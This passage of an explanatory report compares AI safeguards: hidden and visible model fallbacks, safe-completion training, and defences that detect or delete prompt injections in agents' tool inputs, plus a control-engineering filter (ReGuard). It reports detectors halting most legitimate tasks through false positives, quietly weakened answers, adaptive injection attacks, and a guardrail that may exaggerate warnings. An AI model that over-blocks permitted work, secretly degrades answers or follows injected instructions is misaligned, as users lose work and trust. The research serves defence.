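Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the number of requests affected. A researcher testing Fable could not know whether a poor result came from the model or the safeguard. A programmer could spend hours looking for a mistake that the safeguard had caused. Once users knew that Anthropic might weaken an answer without telling them, they had reason to suspect that other poor answers had been weakened.

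Anthropic reversed its decision within two days of the launch. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, because people can probe it to find its limits. An invisible one can target fewer requests, so Anthropic could release it sooner with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

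The argument for secrecy has some merit, since the automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers relied on knowing whether each attempt was blocked. But secrecy hides mistakes from the people best placed to report them, which makes a low estimated rate of false positives harder to check. Anthropic does not seem to have needed secrecy to keep the rate low, since by September 2026 it listed the visible version among the safeguards with few false positives.

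The hidden safeguard may also have affected the model. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The launched version did not increase these signs. When Anthropic consulted Mythos 5, it preferred the visible fallback but still expressed some concerns.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

In February 2026, OpenAI's systems flagged some requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as possible cyber risks and rerouted them to the less capable GPT-5.2. The systems wrongly flagged some users, and OpenAI didn't promise to notify users of rerouting until afterwards.

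Rerouting users to a weaker model without telling them affects trust in much the same way as Anthropic's hidden safeguard, even though the weaker model may be answering as well as it can. The problem is worse in programming tools because their results vary anyway, so a user who gets poor code may blame the prompt, the project or the model before suspecting a classifier.

### Training a model to give the safe part of an answer

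Unlike fallbacks, which rely on classifiers outside the model, safe completion is a way of training the model itself. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works poorly for dual-use questions, because a safety engineer and an arsonist might use the same words to ask how a material ignites.

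Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the person's intent. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed answer to the ignition question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and points to the relevant safety standards might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the third response.

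The reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), so an answer that is completely unsafe or useless scores 0. If the reward were h + s, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer would score 1, the same as a safe but useless one. The model can still refuse, but it gets a higher reward if it explains why and suggests a safe alternative.

OpenAI reports that this training made models safer than refusal training did, especially on dual-use questions, and also more helpful. The remaining failures were less severe. One plausible reason is that a model trained to comply or refuse answers in full when it misjudges a person's intent, while training on the safety of answers still discourages the model from including the most dangerous details.

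The method depends on how well the training scores measure harm. If the safety score misses a dangerous detail, the reward favours including that detail because it makes the answer more helpful. ALTSTEER showed a related risk, since some of its safe alternatives came with harmful details.

### What each response reveals and costs

| Response | What the user can see | What an attacker can learn | Cost of a false positive |
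|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | That the system gave no answer, and sometimes why | That the attempt failed | The whole answer |
| Visible fallback | Which model answered | That a classifier flagged the attempt | The difference between the two models, often for the rest of the conversation |
| Hidden fallback or limits | An ordinary-looking answer | Little, unless they compare many answers | A worse answer and time spent looking for the cause |
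| Safe completion | A partial answer, perhaps with an explanation | Which details the model leaves out | The missing details |

A visible fallback gives an attacker about as much feedback as a refusal, and the API's codes give more by naming the type of classifier that acted. This also helps ordinary users. A programmer whose request triggers the biology classifier can see that something in the project looked like biology and change it.

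Anthropic has tried to make probing more expensive instead of hiding the result. At launch, it did not charge for requests that a classifier refused before the answer began. It now charges for those refusals when they concern biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of reasoning, but cyber refusals before any output remain free. The charge would raise the cost of an automated attack that needs hundreds of thousands of attempts. It also means that a wrongly flagged biologist can pay for both the refused request and the answer from Opus.

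The company also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. This reduces privacy somewhat for every business customer, including those who never trigger a safeguard.

Safe completion gives attackers no separate detection signal to test against, but they could still ask for the missing details in other ways or combine partial answers that each look safe alone. Falling back to a weaker model limits attackers more firmly when the classifier works, because that model can't supply knowledge or skill it lacks. This limit lasts only while the fallback model is weak enough, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Opus 5.5 as well shows how quickly the next model down can need its own safeguards.

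## AI agents: cleaning inputs and correcting actions versus stopping

Stopping an AI agent can leave a job unfinished, whereas a person whose question is refused by a chatbot can ask a different one. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and then opens a hotel's web page, which a classifier flags. If the safeguard halts the agent, the user has a flight but no hotel room.

False positives also add up over a task, because an agent reads many texts from its tools. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, it halts about 18% of tasks that involve ten texts (1 − 0.98¹⁰). At a false positive rate of 10%, it halts about 65% of them.

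A safeguard can correct an agent's inputs by cleaning the text it reads, which is a common defence against prompt injection. It can also correct the agent's actions by replacing a dangerous one before it takes effect.

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, so it can treat part of the material as a request. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a job applicant could write "recommend this candidate" in white text on the white background of a CV. In prompt injection the user is honest, unlike in the function-calling tests of circuit breakers, so there is a legitimate task to complete.

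Many of these defences were developed with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. It has 97 user tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 629 test cases that each pair a user task with an attacker's goal, such as stealing private data. The benchmark compares the final state of the simulated accounts with the expected state to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

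### Halting the agent or deleting the injection

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector that halts the agent with a sanitizer that deletes suspicious text and lets the agent continue. The sanitizer, a small model with 279 million parameters, finds the tokens in a tool's output that belong to instructions aimed at an AI system and deletes them. Instructions meant for people, such as a request to post a form by Friday, should stay.

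With no attack and no defence, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 69.1% of the 97 tasks. It completed 77.3% with the sanitizer and 7.2% with the detector. The sanitizer's apparent gain was eight tasks and may be due to chance. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sanitizer lowered completion by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the detector again cut it to below 10%.

The detector lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 34.7% to zero, while the sanitizer lowered it to 3.5%. But under attack, the agent completed only 7.8% of its users' tasks with the detector, compared with 63.8% with the sanitizer.

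This comparison overstates the drawbacks of blocking, because the two defences used different detectors and the blocking defence's detector flagged far too much. Even with a perfect detector, however, an agent that halts whenever an injection is found can't complete the user's task. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work can therefore succeed by planting text that triggers the detector.

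### Two ways to find the text to delete

PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model, with no additional training, to check a text for injections and copy out any it finds. A program then finds the copied words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the injected texts and flagged 0.56% of the harmless ones. Attack success fell from 54.5% to zero, and task completion under attack rose from 64.3% to 72.0%.

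These results depend on which model does the checking. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected texts until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of harmless texts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to clean inputs. They took 19,000 ordinary examples of a request with accompanying data, inserted an unrelated request into the data, and trained the model to output the data without the inserted request. They also included unaltered examples so that the model would learn to leave clean text alone.

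DataFilter reads the user's request along with the data, because the user may need an instruction that appears in a file. An early version that did not read the request prevented every attack on AgentDojo from succeeding, but it did so by deleting everything that resembled an instruction.

Wang and colleagues compared several defences on a GPT-4o agent. All figures are percentages, and the static columns show results under one of AgentDojo's standard attacks.

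| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, static attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 100 |
| PromptGuard | Detects | 71.1 | 35.7 | 25.9 | 94 |
| DataSentinel | Detects | 36.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 | Not reported |
| PromptArmor | Deletes | 72.2 | 67.1 | 2.5 | 93 |
| DataFilter | Deletes | 79.4 | 72.5 | 0.2 | 83 |

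Wang and colleagues blame false positives for the low completion rate with DataSentinel, which is hard to reconcile with the false positive rate of only 0.10% that Shi and colleagues measured for the same detector. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code was not public. Small differences between defences therefore mean little. Both groups found that deleting works better than detecting under static attack, so that result is more reliable.

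### Attackers who adapt

In the table's adaptive attack, an attacker who knows the defence uses a language model to keep revising the injections. The attack succeeded at least 83% of the time against every defence tested, so neither detecting injections nor deleting them gave much protection.

Shi and colleagues had reported that their adaptive attack succeeded 0.34% of the time against PromptArmor. But that attack was much weaker, succeeding just 37.0% of the time with no defence. As with DiffPure, even an adaptive test can greatly overstate a defence's robustness.

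According to Wang and colleagues, some of the injections that got past DataFilter looked like necessary steps in the user's task. Any safeguard that reads only text faces this basic difficulty. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, a fraudulent payment instruction inside the bill looks much like the rest of it.

Das and colleagues also asked experts to attack an email agent. The experts had the source code but not the sanitizer's weights, and they could see which parts of their email it had deleted. The sanitizer reduced their success rate from 34.4% to 2.8%. A retrained version lowered it to 1.7%, but the experts had designed their attacks against the earlier version.

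Low rates like these can still be a problem when attackers can easily make many attempts. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyses a public challenge in which people attacked a defended email assistant. In one phase, 0.81% of the submissions fully succeeded, and in the other, 0.34% did. At the lower rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could expect about three successes.

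A sanitizer can also delete injected instructions but leave the malicious code that came with them. Das and colleagues' sanitizers did this on questions about code, so attack success fell only from 35.5% to between 33% and 35%.

### Newer sanitizers

Several designs from 2026 try to avoid judging text by its wording alone. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether suspicious text is influencing the agent. After a tool returns text and before the agent acts on it, the system saves the agent's state and reruns its next step several times without letting any action take effect. In some runs, it replaces the tool's text with a cleaned version.

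If an agent proposes to email a stranger after reading the original text but not after reading a cleaned version, the proposal probably came from the text rather than from the user's request. AgentSentry cleans the text, has the agent revise its action, and lets the task continue. It combines evidence from several steps because an injection can take effect long after the agent reads it.

No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in Zhang and colleagues' main tests on AgentDojo, which covered three models and three families of attack. The agents completed 76.1% of their users' tasks under attack, 1.8 to 7.6 percentage points more than with the best other defence. False positive rates ranged from 2.06% to 5.15%, equivalent to two to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. AgentSentry still blocks actions as a last resort, when it cannot establish that the user's task supports them.

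Other designs pass on only what the agent needs. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes extracting the required data in a strict format, so an agent that needs a date receives only a date. This should work well for dates and prices, but it offers less protection when the agent must summarise a whole email. The sanitizer in *CausalArmor* (2026) is a language model instructed to keep only facts relevant to the user's request.

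*SPILLWAY* (2026) blocks forbidden actions and also cleans text before the agent reads it. It cleans the text because an agent that has read an injection may keep working for the attacker even after one of its actions is blocked. The cleaning follows fixed rules and needs no language model.

### False alarms and missing text

Detectors often react to words that are common in attacks, even when the text is harmless. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several detectors on harmless prompts containing such trigger words. One classifier, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own detector, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so this error is avoidable.

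A detector can score well on ordinary tests and still flag many harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured detectors by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its flags are correct. One detector scored above 0.98 but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold lowered this rate to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or above.

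Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on prompts from public sources. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the false-alarm rates do not predict how often a detector would halt ordinary work.

When a sanitizer makes the same kind of mistake, the agent loses part of its input instead of the whole task. DataFilter deleted steps from a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, probably because "Quickly pour in the eggs" resembles a command. The user had asked only for the ingredients of chocolate chip cookies, so the loss did not matter. A user who wanted to cook the carbonara would have received an incomplete recipe, with no sign that steps were missing.

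The consequences could be worse in business documents. SPILLWAY removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed and the new account details. This prevents a common kind of fraud, but it would also remove notice of a genuine change. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that CommandSans might delete legal wording such as "shall", although nobody has demonstrated this. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) deletes suspicious sentences and then neighbouring ones, which could include legitimate text.

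These errors are easier for an operator to investigate than changes to activations, because the operator can store the original text and compare it with the cleaned version. SPILLWAY leaves a placeholder where it removes an instruction, so the agent's model also has evidence that something is missing. A user who sees only the finished task would not know about the removal unless the agent reported it.

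### Correcting the agent's actions

Cleaning text does not help when an agent makes a dangerous decision based on accurate information. Pandya and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025 and then in conference proceedings in July 2026, correct the agent's actions instead. They adapt the safety filter from control engineering, which has three parts:

- The monitor scores the action that the agent proposes.
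- The fallback policy chooses a safer action.
- The switching rule lets the agent's action through if its score is above zero, and otherwise uses the fallback policy's action.

The safe set contains every state from which some course of action still avoids failure. A state can look harmless and lie outside this set, so the monitor has to look ahead. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of a state s, which is its distance from failure. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative number for a collision. The value of a starting state s₀ is

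V(s₀) = max over π of (min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)).

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and sₜ is the state after t steps. V is the largest value, across all policies, of the smallest margin that occurs under each policy. It measures how far from failure the system can stay with the best policy. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from an obstacle and moving at 6 metres per second. Each second, the agent can keep its speed or brake, which lowers the speed by 2 metres per second before the car moves. If the agent brakes every second, the car moves 4 metres, then 2, and stops 4 metres from the obstacle. No policy stops the car farther away, so V = 4.

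If the agent keeps its speed for one second, the car will be 4 metres from the obstacle but will need 6 metres to stop. V is then 4 − 6 = −2, and the car will crash whether the agent brakes or does nothing.

The monitor scores each action as the smaller of the margin just after the action and the value of the state it leads to. At 10 metres, keeping speed scores min(4, −2) = −2, while braking scores min(6, 4) = 4. The filter therefore overrides an agent that chooses to keep its speed. At 20 metres, keeping speed scores min(14, 8) = 8, so the filter does not intervene.

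A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the car maintain its speed when 10 metres away, because the car would not crash within that second. It would raise the alarm a second later, when no fallback could prevent the crash.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Calculating V exactly is impossible for most real tasks, so Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard to estimate it. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and used reinforcement learning in simulators that measured the consequences of each action. ReGuard takes a text description of the situation and scores the possible actions. These scores serve as the monitor, and the fallback policy favours the actions with the highest scores.

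In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues simulated a car moving at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, the agent could steer left, steer right or go straight. It failed if it hit an obstacle or left the road. When ReGuard did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail that received exact positions instead of text reached the goal in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, reached it in 39.5%.

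To compare ReGuard with blocking, Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on the same driving task. It stopped the simulation if it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. They tested both guardrails on three Llama agents with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All three agents reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other guardrail.

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because ending the simulation prevented the crash; a real car would have kept moving. The agents reached the goal no more often than they did without a guardrail.

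Giving LlamaGuard a fallback policy barely helped. One of the fallback policies reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but LlamaGuard switched to it too late, as with the car 4 metres from the obstacle. Adding a good fallback therefore does not always turn a blocker into a corrector, because the detector also has to act while recovery is still possible.

ReGuard's monitor rarely interfered unnecessarily, approving 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. It let the rest through because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

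In the shopping test, an agent had to bring an online shopping cart below $50 before checkout. In Pandya and colleagues' worked example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89 and the agent could remove only five. An unprotected agent first removed items worth $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The lowest total it could then reach with its two remaining removals was $50.99, so it could no longer succeed. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

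ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept within the budget for seven of the eight carts tested. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B did so for five, a difference of only two carts. The test did not include a blocker, but one that refused to check out any over-budget cart would have kept within the budget every time. The only advantage of correction here is that the user still gets their shopping.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model, but only when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of runs still failed.

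Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering direction in this test, so the results measure how well it persuaded the driver. For the driver who wanted urgency, it stressed the danger and wrote its instruction in capital letters. Training a guardrail to persuade could also teach it to exaggerate, which would make its warnings less trustworthy.

### Where the method applies

The method needs a measurable form of failure and a simulator in which the guardrail can fail safely during training. Distance and money are easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure how close an agent is to leaking a secret or damaging someone's reputation. Each guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, and training does not guarantee that its estimates of V are correct.

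The test domains are also simple. Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could compare ReGuard with a near-ideal safety filter, and they do not propose that language models should drive cars. None of their tests included an attacker, and the text descriptions were accurate. A prompt injection that changed the reported position of an obstacle could mislead both the guardrail and the agent, so inputs still need protection even when a system corrects actions.

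### Asking a person

A system that halts a task can pause and ask a person what to do instead of abandoning it, which removes much of the disadvantage of stopping. This is a strong argument for blocking in agents that handle email or purchases, because an unsent message or an unpaid order can usually wait. In terms of the value function, waiting is a fallback policy that works well when the margin does not shrink in the meantime. It does not help the car 10 metres from the obstacle, because waiting for an answer there is the same as doing nothing.

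The person also has to be available and pay attention. With the detector that Das and colleagues tested, a GPT-4o agent completed 60 fewer of the 97 harmless tasks than it did without a defence, so it would have had to ask for help on roughly 60 of them. Someone who sees mostly false alarms may start to approve requests without reading them. People can judge a proposed payment more easily than a suspicious paragraph in a long document, so it makes sense to ask them only about actions that are hard to undo and let a sanitizer handle the text the agent reads.
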